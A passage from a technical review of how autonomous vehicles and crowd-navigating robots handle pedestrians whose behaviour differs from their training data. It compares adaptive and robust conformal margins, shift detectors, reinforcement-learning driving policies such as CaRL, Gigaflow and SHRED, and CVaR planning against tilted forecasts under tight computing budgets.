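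Their robot differs from that of Yao and colleagues mainly in its margins and its training. The margins are ellipses that stretch in the direction of the largest recent errors, so they can cover someone who keeps getting further ahead of the forecast without widening at the sides. In training, the safety penalty depends on the CVaR of the cost of whole runs, so the worst runs count most.

| System | Familiar crowd | Speed-up during the run | Crossing flow | Merging flow |
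|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdNav++ | 87.60% | 53.92% | 60.56% | 62.24% |
| Yao and colleagues, retested | 97.28% | 69.76% | 70.64% | 77.36% |
| Li and colleagues | 97.76% | 75.44% | 77.68% | 84.80% |

The speed-up lowered their robot's result by 22 points and that of Yao and colleagues' method by almost 28, compared with 10 in the earlier test with rushing people. Many more people changed speed this time, and they did so partway through, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two differences. Either way, robustness to a few fast walkers gave little indication of what would happen when most of the crowd sped up.

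The new elliptical margins contributed very little to success in the speed-up case. When Li and colleagues went back to circular margins but kept the new training, success fell by only 0.96 points. The ellipses helped more in the crossing flow, where they raised success by 5.36 points.

The crossing flow also shows the margins lagging. Li and colleagues measured *coverage*, the share of true positions inside the margin, at three moments, against a target of 90%. These figures are for forecasts one step (0.25 seconds) ahead.

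| Time into the run | Coverage, circles | Average area, circles | Coverage, ellipses | Average area, ellipses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 88% | 0.10 m² | 88% | 0.09 m² |
| 10 s | 52% | 1.07 m² | 74% | 0.56 m² |
| 20 s | 91% | 2.06 m² | 90% | 0.45 m² |

At 10 seconds, the circles had grown to ten times their earlier area but still missed almost half of the true positions. Their coverage had recovered by 20 seconds, but successful runs took 17 to 19 seconds on average, so the last row probably describes a minority of unusually slow runs. Averaged over all time steps, the circles contained 77% of the true positions and the ellipses 81%.

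Part of the shortfall arises because Li and colleagues capped the size of the margins to keep them usable for navigation, limiting the circles to a radius of 1 m. They note that the cap removes the guarantee of 90% coverage. Yao and colleagues had measured coverage of 90% to 92%, but they give no separate figures for their shifted crowds.

### From slow robots to cars

In the worked example, the margin takes 1.5 seconds to catch up. In that time, a robot at 1 m/s moves 1.5 m and a car at 14 m/s moves 21 m. The robot can also stop or move sideways almost at once, so a delay that still lets it barely avoid a collision could be fatal with a car.

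In other respects, the simulated crowds are harder to drive through than most streets. Twenty people share 144 m², all of them ignore the robot, and in the shifted tests many walk faster than it can drive. Some could walk into the robot while it stood still, and the simulation would count that as a collision. The 24% collision rate that Li and colleagues report for the speed-up test is therefore not an estimate of how often a car would hit someone.

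Comparisons between methods in the same crowd are more likely to carry over to cars, and so is the delay before the margins recover, which depends mainly on the update rule, the time between updates and the size of the forecast errors. A car using the same rule would probably also have margins that were too small for a while, and it would travel much farther during that time.

Neither study tested people who become unusually slow. The speed-up test starts at 0.8 times normal speed, which is within the range used in training. A circular margin treats errors in either direction the same, so it should respond to people slowing down as it does to people speeding up. A 25% slowdown is still worth testing, because it changes who ends up in the vehicle's path.

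Both teams also ran their policies on small wheeled robots among real people, without further training. These trials show that the software can work with real sensors, one of which scanned only about six times a second. The trials don't measure how well the software copes when pedestrians behave differently from the training data.

### Preparing for a bounded shift in advance

A system could avoid the delay if it had the right margin from the start. *When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this when the shift depends on a quantity the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. The method trains a generative model to produce typical forecast errors for any value of that quantity. On the road, the vehicle measures the current value, generates several hundred artificial errors and uses them to set the margin.

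The generated errors may not match the real ones, so the method adds a reserve. Developers set a limit, r, on how far the real error distribution can be from the generated one. The distributions within that limit form the ambiguity set, and the margin has to work for all of them. With the distance measure used in the experiments, r is in effect the largest amount by which real errors can exceed the generated ones. If 90% of the generated errors are below 0.5 m and r is 0.3 m, a margin of 0.8 m is enough. In the worked example, a car with that margin would not have needed to catch up.

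This *robust conformal prediction* offers a stronger guarantee than the adaptive kind, because it limits the probability of a safety violation at any point in a run to, say, 10%, rather than limiting an average over time. It also needs stronger assumptions, namely that the observable quantity captures the change in behaviour, that the limit r is right, and that the planner finds a path outside the margins at every step. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that knowing r requires some prior knowledge. They estimate it from a little data from the new environment or, if there is none, from similar environments.

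The method was tested in a simulated two-lane corridor with one vehicle and two moving obstacles. The vehicle briefly measured the obstacles' average sideways speed and used it as the observable quantity. Across ten changed environments, five of which the generative model had not seen in training, the robust margins kept the vehicle almost perfectly safe and met the 90% coverage target. Fixed margins from the original environment often led to collisions when the vehicle followed a single plan from start to finish. Replanning at every step prevented many of these collisions even when coverage was poor, so part of the safety came from replanning alone.

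The shifts were small. The obstacles' speed range moved from 0.5–1.0 m/s to 0.55–1.05 m/s, and their destinations moved sideways. A 25% slowdown would be a much larger change. Generating the artificial errors also raised the computing time per decision from 42 milliseconds to as much as half a second. A car at 14 m/s travels 7 m in half a second.

The method suits changes that a vehicle can recognise before it meets the pedestrian, such as a crowded street or heavy rain. It is less useful when a pedestrian slows down to look at a phone. Rahaman and colleagues leave two cases for future work: pedestrians whose behaviour changes several times, and pedestrians who change their behaviour in response to the vehicle.

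### Detecting unfamiliar behaviour

Another option is to leave the forecasts alone and estimate when not to trust them. To do this, De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, split a road user's observed track into two halves and train an additional network to forecast the second half from the first. Because the vehicle already has both halves, it can check this forecast immediately, without waiting to see where the road user goes next.

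The method uses the gradient as a warning. The gradient measures how much the network's internal values would have to change to fit the second half better, so a large one should mean that the motion is unfamiliar. The size of the forecast error was almost useless for this purpose. Calculating the gradient takes 3 to 4 milliseconds and doesn't alter the original predictor.

De Vita and colleagues report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar scene gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing would give 50%. On recordings from new cities and in new weather, the method reached 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method. The familiar scene still got the higher warning score in almost three comparisons out of ten. A car that slowed down at every warning would either often slow down needlessly or miss many real shifts.

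In a test closer to a change in walking speed, the researchers removed the faster half of the recorded tracks from the training data and tested whether the detector could identify them. It scored 79.2%, compared with 70.8% for the best alternative. But the results varied between runs, and unfamiliar tracks in this dataset often produced smaller gradients than familiar ones, the opposite of what the method relies on. The researchers suspect that removing so much data kept the predictor from training properly. To set a reliable alarm, developers would need to know in advance whether unfamiliar tracks would produce larger or smaller gradients.

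The detector did better in simulated traffic. After training on 10,000 safe runs, it separated safe runs from those one second away from a collision with an AUROC of about 96% at intersections and roundabouts. At 14 m/s, one second of warning would leave the car 14 m to stop, but it would need about 21 m with the braking limits of the Uber test car in Tempe. Braking would still make the impact less severe.

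The recorded tests don't single out pedestrians, and the simulated ones involve only vehicles. The method assumes the unfamiliar behaviour is already visible in the track, so it can't warn of a slowdown that hasn't begun. Developers still have to decide what the car should do after an alarm, such as slow down, widen its margins or use a higher risk level.

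## Training the driving policy on varied behaviour

A system that corrects its forecasts while driving has to make some errors first. Developers can instead train the driving policy in a simulator, where it can make errors among simulated pedestrians who dawdle, hurry or step out without looking. The argument is that a policy trained among many kinds of road user is more robust and needs less explicit risk calculation, because it has already learned which situations tend to end badly.

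### Learning by driving

The usual method is *reinforcement learning*, which trains a neural network by trial and error. It repeats this cycle:

1. A simulator places the car and other road users on a map and gives the car a destination.
2. The simulator varies the other road users, for example by giving each one a different top speed or willingness to take risks.
3. The policy receives the positions and speeds of everyone nearby and chooses how to steer and accelerate. Everyone moves a fraction of a second forward, and the policy chooses again.
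4. A formula rewards progress and penalises collisions and other faults.
5. The training algorithm makes actions that earned more than expected more likely and the others less likely.

In *closed-loop training*, the car has to deal with the results of its own actions. A network that learns by imitating recorded drivers gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes.

On the road, the network turns the latest observation into an action in one pass, without sampling forecasts or scoring candidate paths. As with an end-to-end network, engineers have no separate forecast to inspect.

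### CaRL's reward and its recorded pedestrians

Many earlier driving policies learned from a sum of separate rewards for speed, position and so on, which can create loopholes. One popular formula rewarded the car for standing still at a red light, so some policies learned to wait at green lights until they turned red. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, replaced the sum with a single reward for completing the route:

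$$r_t=\mathrm{RC}_t\prod_i p_{i,t}-T$$

RC is the share of the route that the car completes in one time step. Each factor p is normally 1 and falls below 1 for a minor fault such as speeding. T is 1 for a collision or for running a red light, and 0 otherwise. A collision also ends the run, so the car gets no reward for the rest of the route.

For nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues trained the policy on 500 million simulation steps from about 269,000 recorded scenes. They added a small reward for every moment without a serious fault, because nuPlan scenes continue after the car has finished its route. The network is small, with 2 million parameters, and takes 14 milliseconds per decision, compared with 104 for PDM-Closed and 237 for PLUTO. Its input still includes forecasts of where each nearby vehicle would go at constant velocity.

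In half of CaRL's training runs, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. In the rest, they followed a simple rule for keeping their distance, so they reacted to the car CaRL was driving. Pedestrians repeated their recorded movements in every run, so they never reacted to the car. Jaeger and colleagues report that pedestrians remained a problem for CaRL on nuPlan, probably because they are small and move more freely than cars.

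### Gigaflow and self-play

In *self-play*, the policy also controls the other road users. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a later self-play system, points out that training automatically gets harder because the surrounding traffic improves along with the policy.

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, did this on a very large scale with a simulator called Gigaflow. It runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, all controlled by the same network. These are some of the things it randomises:

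| What varies | Range |
|---|---|
| Size of each road user | 0.8 to 7 m long, 0.8 to 3 m wide |
| Top speed | about 13 to 30 m/s |
| Basic penalty for a collision | 0 to 3 |
| Penalty for running a red light | 0 to 1 |
| Traffic lights | random timings, and no working lights in 20% of runs |
| Inattention | up to 5% of road users sometimes fail to see other vehicles |
| Sudden braking | up to 10% brake sharply at random moments |

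The network receives the settings of only the road user it controls. These inputs don't show whether an approaching driver is careful or reckless, so the network has to learn to allow for both. Developers can also choose cautious settings for the trained policy without retraining it, much as an operator can raise σ in a planner that uses CVaR.

Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics cards. At the reported cost of under $5 per million km, the whole run cost less than $8,000.

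Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then tested the policy on three benchmarks without further training:

| Benchmark | Measure | Gigaflow | Best alternative reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan, with vehicles that react | Score out of 100 | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | Score out of 100 | 92 | 83 |
| Waymax, based on Waymo recordings | Scenes with a collision | 0.43% | 4.59% |

The nuPlan and Waymax results are impressive because the policy had never trained on recorded driving. CARLA was a less demanding test, since Gigaflow's training maps were altered versions of CARLA's. A version of CaRL trained on nuPlan's own scenes reached 93.1 on nuPlan with a thousandth as many simulation steps, so large-scale self-play isn't the only way to score well there.

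The policy also drove an average of 3 million km between incidents in a long simulated test. This figure doesn't show how it copes with unfamiliar pedestrians, because the same policy, set to drive cautiously, controlled every road user in the test, and none was smaller than 2 m by 1.5 m.

Other researchers may find such results hard to repeat. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's approach with open software, for driving in the city of Tartu. The resulting models performed worse than Gigaflow's.

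### Pedestrians who move like small cars

The road users that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe as pedestrians in Gigaflow are very small vehicles. They start on the road, and none of them waits on the pavement and decides whether to cross. They earn rewards for keeping to a lane and steer like a car. Based on the published steering limits, the smallest has a turning radius of about 0.8 m, and it can't step sideways or turn on the spot. The settings draw top speed from the same range for every size of road user.

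The policy nevertheless dealt fairly well with recorded pedestrians. It had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed all 15 and attributed four to pedestrians who walked into the car while it was stopped or already taking evasive action. These pedestrians were replayed from recordings, so they couldn't react to the car.

The CARLA results are less reassuring. About a fifth of the policy's faults there happened when pedestrians or cyclists darted into the road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues argue that a policy could avoid these collisions only by specialising heavily in that scenario. On the Longest6 routes, a driver that other researchers had designed by hand for CARLA hit no pedestrians, while Gigaflow's policy hit 0.02 per kilometre. The hand-designed driver had more collisions with vehicles, at 0.20 per kilometre compared with 0.08 for Gigaflow's policy.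 One would expect this pattern if the policy had trained among a huge variety of vehicles but no realistic pedestrians.

In *SHRED*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) fill this gap by training vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians together, each with their own way of moving. The pedestrians can stop instantly, start at crosswalks or the edge of the road, and head for destinations along pavements and crossings. They receive a mild penalty for walking in the road, so they usually wait at the kerb but sometimes jaywalk. The simulator randomises their size, movement and rewards, and a vehicle's collision penalty doubles if it hits a pedestrian.

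SHRED scored 0.631 and Gigaflow 0.619 on a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. When Chang and colleagues gave every road user the same dynamics and rewards, SHRED's score fell to 0.604. On InterPlan, a set of 80 difficult scenes, the policy trained with all three kinds of road user drove better than the one trained with vehicles alone, and the gain was largest in scenes with many interactions.

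This is the most direct evidence that simulated pedestrians improve a driving policy, but it compares training with and without pedestrians and cyclists, so it doesn't test whether a wider range of pedestrian behaviour helps. *DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-play over training a single car among mixed traffic, but its self-play included only vehicles. Which road users are simulated may therefore matter more than whether they are all learning.

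### Why CaRL held up in new cities

When Canevaro and colleagues tested five planners in unfamiliar cities, CaRL lost the smallest share of its score. They suggest three possible reasons but did not run experiments to separate them, so the result is only tentative evidence for learning from experience.

One possible explanation is that CaRL's reward closely matches the benchmark's scoring formula, which is the same in every city. This is especially likely for the version they appear to have tested, because its nuPlan scores (93.87 and 93.12) are identical to those of a variant that Jaeger and colleagues tuned by copying the formula's weights for progress, comfort, speed and time to collision. But a matching objective can't be the whole explanation, because PDM-Closed also chooses its paths with a formula similar to nuPlan's, and it lost about half of its score.

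CaRL may also have benefited from trying random actions in training, which forced it to recover from awkward positions. It stayed steady when Canevaro and colleagues disturbed the car's controls, which supports this explanation. But recovering from the car's own errors is a different problem from responding to a pedestrian who slows down.

The remaining suggested explanation is that CaRL trained with both replayed and reactive traffic. That could explain why it handles unfamiliar drivers well, but not unfamiliar pedestrians, because its pedestrians were the same in both. In pedestrian-heavy Munich, CaRL led PDM-Closed by less than a point with replayed traffic and by about eight points when the other cars reacted.

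CaRL's result is therefore good evidence that closed-loop training helps, but it only weakly supports varying pedestrian behaviour during training. Reinforcement learning alone isn't enough to handle changed behaviour, since the crowd robots described earlier also learned by trial and error and still succeeded much less often when people sped up.

### Whose pedestrians?

A policy trained in simulation depends on the simulated pedestrians, just as a predictor depends on the pedestrians in its recordings. If no simulated pedestrian slows down halfway across the road, the policy isn't trained to handle this. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, list the behaviour of other road users among the subtle differences between simulation and reality that can make a policy fail outside its simulator.

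Each way of creating simulated pedestrians has its own bias. Recorded pedestrians behave realistically, but they respond to the car in the recording instead of the simulated one. Someone who crossed because the original driver slowed down will still cross if the simulated car speeds up, and someone who waited for the original driver will keep waiting even if the simulated car stops to let them cross.

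Pedestrians in self-play do react, but they learn to avoid collisions because collisions reduce their reward. A car trained among them could learn to rely on people getting out of its way, as the crowd robot did when it trained among people who avoided it. Gigaflow's inattentive road users are a sensible precaution against this. *SPACeR* (2025) warns more generally that policies trained by self-play can drift from human behaviour and fail to coordinate safely with people.

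One remedy is to add recordings of people to self-play, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) do in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. But *TerraZero* points out that imitation ties a policy to the behaviour in the recordings, a dependence that self-play was meant to remove. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) instead runs self-play on a map of the city where the car will drive. The map shows where the streets go but not how quickly people there walk or how readily they yield.

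### The case for a very wide range

Supporters of randomisation can reply that a simulator can be inaccurate as long as it varies enough for real behaviour to fall within its range. Gigaflow partly supports this, because its policy drove well among recorded people after training with crude substitutes for them.

The reply works best for differences the car can detect. In the earlier crossing example, a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s gets clear of the car and one walking at 1.125 m/s doesn't. A policy trained among pedestrians walking at 0.5 to 2.5 m/s would have encountered both speeds and could learn to brake only for the slower pedestrian. If everyone in training had walked at about 1.5 m/s, the policy could have ignored walking speed without losing any reward.

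Some differences in pedestrians' behaviour show only in their past movement. CaRL and Gigaflow's policy receive current speeds but no record of earlier movement, so they can't distinguish someone who has just hesitated from someone who has walked steadily. SHRED's network has a memory, so it could in principle learn to use this information.

Training on a wide range of behaviour helps less when no cue reveals the behaviour in time, because standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward. With the invented penalties used earlier (8 for hitting a pedestrian and 1.5 for easing off), keeping speed gives a higher average reward unless more than 1.5 / 8, or about 19%, of the simulated pedestrians slow down without warning. If 10% do, the policy learns to keep its speed even though training has included the behaviour many thousands of times.

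Developers can correct this by making such pedestrians more common in the simulator or by raising the penalty. With a penalty of 30, the policy would learn to ease off once more than 5% of pedestrians slowed down. The vehicle then doesn't have to calculate risk on the road, because its developers decided during training how much risk it should take.

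## The two approaches compared when few forecasts can be drawn

A policy trained in simulation draws no forecast samples on the road. For a vehicle that does draw them, each sample takes computing time, and the number needed depends on whether developers build caution into the planner or into the forecasts. A planner that computes CVaR needs enough samples to include rare, dangerous futures. If the forecasts are already tilted toward those futures, the planner only has to average the samples, and a few may be enough.

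### Why a small sample hides danger

Suppose a plan has a cost of 1 with probability 5% and a cost of 0 otherwise. At σ = 0.95, its true CVaR is 1. The planner has to estimate this value from K forecast samples.

*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) estimates CVaR by applying the CVaR formula to the samples. In effect, this averages the costs of the worst share of them, counting one sample only in part if the share isn't a whole number of samples. If the share is less than one sample, the estimate is the worst sample's cost. When K is 1, the estimate is therefore the only sample's cost whatever the risk level, so a CVaR planner makes the same choices as a risk-neutral one.

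The table shows what happens as K grows:

| Samples | Chance that none shows the danger | Average estimate of CVaR (true value 1) | Average estimate of the mean (true value 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 44% | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| 64 | 4% | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| 256 | less than 0.001% | 0.89 | 0.05 |

The estimate of the mean is right on average at every sample size, although any single estimate may be far off. The estimate of CVaR is too low on average, even with 64 samples. The worst 5% of 64 samples is 3.2 samples, and about 60% of the time the danger appears in three or fewer, which puts the estimate below 1. When the danger appears in more than three, the estimate can't rise above 1, so these draws don't offset the low estimates. Nishimura and colleagues designed *RAP* to address this underestimation of risk.

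Searching for the best plan makes the problem worse, because the search favours plans whose dangers the samples missed. Suppose two plans each hit the pedestrian in a different 5% of futures. With ten samples, each plan has a 60% chance of showing no collision, and there is an 85% chance that at least one of them shows none. A planner that compares 1,000 candidates has many more opportunities to pick a plan that only looks safe. Han and Zhu address this by proving that, with enough samples, the CVaR estimates for all the planner's options are probably all close to the values implied by the planner's own model of the future.

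The number of samples that such proofs require rises steeply with the risk level. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* shows that CVaR can magnify an error in the estimated distribution of costs by a factor of up to 1/(1 − σ). At σ = 0.95 that factor is 20, so in the worst case, keeping the error equally small takes 20² = 400 times as many samples as at σ = 0. However, Pariente and Indelman call their own requirement conservative, and their planners did well with 200 samples at σ = 0.9, far fewer than the theory requires.

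### What one tilted forecast can do

In the earlier invented example of a pedestrian who might dawdle, a CVaR planner that uses all ten forecasts eases off at σ = 0.8. The table shows how often a planner would ease off if it drew only a few samples, either from the original forecasts or from the tilted ones that stay closest to them.

| Samples | Ordinary forecasts, scored by CVaR | Tilted forecasts, scored by the average |
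|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 68% |
| 4 | 59% | 98% |

Tilting helps a lot, but a single tilted forecast still leads to the wrong decision almost a third of the time. A car that drew a new forecast several times a second might alternate between keeping its speed and slowing down. A single forecast is reliable only if the tilted forecasts are all similar.

### RAP's planning experiment

Nishimura and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulation with one car and one pedestrian. The car has a reference speed of 14 m/s, and the pedestrian walks near its path. The planner uses the search described earlier, known as the *cross-entropy method*, with ten rounds of 100 candidates.

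The cost depends on *time to collision*. At any moment, let Δp be the pedestrian's position relative to the car and Δv the pedestrian's velocity relative to the car. If both keep their current velocities, the time until they are closest and the distance between them at that time are

$$t^{*}=-\frac{\Delta p\cdot\Delta v}{|\Delta v|^{2}},\qquad d^{*}=\big|\Delta p+t^{*}\Delta v\big|$$

The cost is high when t* and d* are both small, so a pedestrian who will be close to the car very soon adds much more to it than one who will pass at a distance or many seconds later.

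In the earlier crossing example, a car travelling at 14 m/s is 42 m from the crossing point. If the pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s, the two are closest after 3.0 seconds, when the pedestrian is 1.3 m from the centre of the car's path. At 1.125 m/s, the time is the same but the distance falls to 0.2 m, so the slowdown raises the cost almost entirely through d*.

In the first comparison, pedestrians behaved as they did in the training data. Over 500 simulated episodes, the planner with tilted forecasts did better than the CVaR planner when each drew fewer than 16 samples. With more samples, the gap largely disappeared.

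The figure of 16 probably depends on this simulation. If its pedestrians behave like those in the *didactic setting*, both slow and fast walking are common, so a few ordinary samples will usually include the dangerous speed. For a rarer danger with a probability of 1%, the planner would need 299 samples to have a 95% chance of drawing it at least once.

### When the pedestrian walks 25% slower

Nishimura and colleagues then slowed the pedestrian by 25% without retraining the predictor. Lower costs are safer.

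| Pedestrian's speed | Forecasts | Scored by | Samples | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | Ordinary | Average | 64 | 0.23 |
| 25% slower | Ordinary | Average | 64 | 0.44 |
| 25% slower | Ordinary | CVaR | 64 | 0.37 |
| 25% slower | Tilted | Average | 64 | 0.34 |
| 25% slower | Ordinary | CVaR | 1 | 0.46 |
| 25% slower | Tilted | Average | 1 | 0.34 |

The slowdown nearly doubled the cost for the risk-neutral planner with ordinary forecasts. With 64 samples, CVaR removed a third of the increase and tilted forecasts removed nearly half. The difference of 0.03 between the two is too small to show that one is better, especially in a single simulated scene.

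With one sample, tilted forecasts were clearly better, at 0.34 compared with 0.46 for the CVaR planner. CVaR has no effect on a single sample, so this planner would make the same decisions as a risk-neutral planner with one ordinary forecast, which the experiment does not list separately. Its 0.46 is close to the 0.44 for the risk-neutral planner with 64 samples. In this scene, extra samples therefore made little difference unless the planner used them to account for the worst outcomes.

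Tilted forecasts gave the same result with one sample as with 64, which is surprising because one tilted sample was so unreliable in the invented example. One sample was probably enough here because RAP's tilted forecasts vary less. In the didactic setting, the safer way of walking nearly vanished from them at the highest risk level, so any one sample resembled the rest.

The best argument for RAP is that one tilted forecast did at least as well as CVaR with 64 ordinary ones, and the planner computed only a sixty-fourth as many scores. Few developers would run a CVaR planner on one sample, so tests with 4, 8 and 16 samples under the same shift would have been more useful. A developer short of computing time might choose one of those numbers.

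Neither approach brought the cost back to 0.23, but that target may be too strict, because a slow pedestrian could make the scene more dangerous even for a planner with perfect forecasts. Testing a predictor retrained on slower pedestrians would have shown how much of the increase was avoidable.

The experiment is also limited because Nishimura and colleagues drew the tilted forecasts once, for the plan from which the search began, and reused them for every candidate. This saves time, but the forecasts may exaggerate the wrong danger for candidates that differ a lot from the starting plan. With one pedestrian and a car driving straight, most candidates are similar, so the error is probably small. It could be larger at a junction, where turning and waiting could endanger different pedestrians.

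### Work on the road and work beforehand

With 64 forecasts, RAP's planner computes 64,000 scores per decision for a single pedestrian. If 20 pedestrians are nearby and the planner scores each of them separately, it computes 1.28 million scores, compared with 20,000 if it uses one forecast per pedestrian.

Modern hardware can compute this many scores quickly. The time-to-collision formulas take roughly 20 arithmetic operations per time step, so scoring a path with 50 time steps takes about 1,000 operations, and 64,000 scores take 64 million. A graphics card doing 100 billion operations a second, a small fraction of what current cards can do, would finish in less than a millisecond. This estimate leaves out software overhead, and the ten rounds of search have to run one after another.

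RAP moves the work into training. Training the second encoder on the Waymo data took 106 hours on one graphics card. Suppose, using invented numbers, that CVaR added 5 milliseconds to each decision and the car made ten decisions a second. The extra work would occupy a card 5% of the time, so it would add up to 106 hours after 2,120 hours of driving. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would reach that in about two days.

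The time needed to compute a decision on the road usually matters more than total computing time. Training can run overnight or for a week, but a decision that arrives half a second late may be useless. RAP's training is therefore worthwhile when the planner would otherwise miss its deadline, but not when the vehicle has time to spare or engineers often change the cost function.

### Better ways to find the tail

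Supporters of caution in the planner can reply that *importance sampling* lets it find rare dangers without relying on luck. This method draws dangerous futures more often than they occur, then gives each one a smaller weight to compensate. In the earlier example, a cyclist has a 5% chance of crossing in front of the car. If the planner draws the crossing half the time, each crossing gets a weight of 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and each right turn gets 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9.

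If the cyclist crossing carries a penalty of 1 and turning right a penalty of 0, the true CVaR at σ = 0.95 is again 1. The estimate averages 0.40 with ten ordinary samples and 0.83 with ten weighted ones, which is slightly better than with 64 ordinary samples. The weights also preserve the real probabilities, so other software can use the same samples without treating the cyclist as having a 50% chance of crossing.

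It is hard to know in advance which futures to draw more often. In *LEADER*, Danesh, Cai and Hsu (2022) trained a neural network to choose them. The network is trained to pick the behaviour that would make the planner's results worst, while the planner looks for the best response. They tested the system in simulated traffic on maps of a square in Addis Ababa, a roundabout in Swindon and a highway in Singapore. Across 400 runs with unfamiliar routes and starting conditions, it had 0.007 collisions per 1,000 time steps. Two similar planners had 0.014 and 0.016. One sampled all of a road user's possible routes equally, and the other favoured routes that led to an early collision.

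This method also does more of its computation during training. It needed about 19 hours of training, with 12 planners running in parallel, to outperform the better of the two comparison planners. Danesh and colleagues used the weights to estimate the average outcome, so their planner accounts for rare dangers but, unlike CVaR, doesn't give them extra importance. The network chooses only among routes, so it would not help with a pedestrian who takes the expected route at an unexpected speed.

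*An adaptive importance sampling algorithm for risk-averse optimization* (2025) applies importance sampling to CVaR. According to the paper, the gradients used to improve a plan typically become noisier as the risk level rises, so methods that adjust their sample size to the noise need more samples.

A planner could also combine RAP with importance sampling. RAP's second encoder produces dangerous futures, and the probability of each latent vector is known under both the original and the tilted distribution. The planner could therefore draw tilted forecasts, reweight them to their original probabilities and compute CVaR separately for each candidate. This would correct the error from tilting the forecasts for a single plan, but the estimates would be less precise for plans that are dangerous in other futures. Nishimura and colleagues did not test this combination in their planning experiments.

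Another option is to sample locations instead of possible futures. *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that considers 400 candidate paths over the next four seconds. At each of 20 time steps, it scatters 20,000 points over the area the paths cover and calculates how likely a pedestrian is to be at each point. It then estimates each path's collision probability from the points near it, using the same set of points for all 400 paths. A rare danger always adds to the estimate, so the planner doesn't need to draw a forecast that includes it.

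In tests, the planner steered a simulated robot down a corridor. The robot forecast that people would walk at constant velocity, but the simulated people steered around the robot and each other, a deliberate mismatch. With 12 pedestrians, the robot reached the end without a collision in 98% of runs, compared with 43% for a version that planned around only the average forecast. All the runs had this mismatch, so the results don't show how much of the difference was due to it. The method also needs a predictor that supplies a probability for every location. RAP's predictor produces only sample paths, so developers would have to draw many of these paths to estimate the probabilities.

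A neural network can also learn to estimate the tail directly. In Zhao and colleagues' RiSE-Drive, the network generates four futures for each candidate path and uses them to estimate ten *quantiles*, values that mark off successive shares of the possible outcomes. The system calculates CVaR as the average of the worst two quantiles. Training penalises overestimates and underestimates by different amounts for each output, which pushes it towards its own quantile. The network can thus use thousands of similar training scenes to estimate a tail that four futures could not represent by themselves.

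Like RAP, RiSE-Drive does the difficult part in training and would need retraining if engineers changed the scoring. Unlike RAP, it estimates the tail separately for each candidate, so it avoids the problem of forecasts tilted for the wrong plan. With ten quantiles, however, the worst one represents about a tenth of the outcomes, so the estimate could easily miss a danger with a probability of 1%.

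### Planning times in 2025 and 2026

Recent planners show how much a vehicle or robot can compute before its next decision. The last column gives the distance a car travels at 14 m/s before that decision.

| Planner | Work per decision | Time | Distance at 14 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trevisan and colleagues (2025) | 400 paths, 20,000 points per time step | 97 to 119 ms | 1.4 to 1.7 m |
| Vec-QMDP (2026) | More than 10,000 futures | 14 ms | 0.2 m |
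| Han and Zhu (2026) | CVaR over a short list of obstacle motions | about 500 ms | 7 m |
| *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) | 200 samples of the current situation | up to 4 s | up to 56 m |

The fastest of these is *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the car maker Li Auto. It runs on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. Such processors can apply one instruction to several numbers at once, but most planning software scatters its data in memory in a way that prevents this. Jin and colleagues rearranged the data so that each processor core could simulate several futures at once. In the same planning time, their software searched 227 to 1,073 times as much as an established planner that simulates futures one by one. On nuPlan, it drove better than leading learned planners.

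Vec-QMDP averages over its futures, so it is risk-neutral. Replacing the average with CVaR at the last step would take little extra computation, because the planner already has a value for each future. The result might still understate the danger, because the planner saves time by assuming that the true future will be revealed after its first action, which lasts two seconds. In a future where a pedestrian steps out, it therefore plans as if the car could prepare for this before it happened. A real car might have to wait until the pedestrian moved, so the outcome could be worse than the planner's estimate.

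Trevisan and colleagues measured their times on a laptop with a graphics card, and the times fit easily within the robot's 200 ms planning cycle. A version of the planner that ignored risk took 48 to 86 ms in the same tests, so estimating collision probabilities added roughly 30 to 50 ms. Trevisan and colleagues wrote their software in PyTorch, a general-purpose toolkit for neural networks, and cite work in which code written directly for the graphics card ran planners of this type up to 100 times faster.

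The slower times are weaker evidence of a hardware limit. Pariente and Indelman set the four-second allowance in the last row for research software on small test problems, and they report that their method kept its advantage with 50 to 500 samples. Han and Zhu's half second is a more serious problem because a robot among moving obstacles has to act on the result, but their planner does much more than average the worst outcomes.

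Drawing and scoring 64 forecasts should therefore be practical for a car with modern hardware and a planner written for the task. In RAP's own test with the slower pedestrian, CVaR with 64 forecasts did almost as well as tilted forecasts. Needing only one forecast helps most with planners that can't easily accept more, such as the rule-based PDM-Closed, and with small robots that have weak processors.

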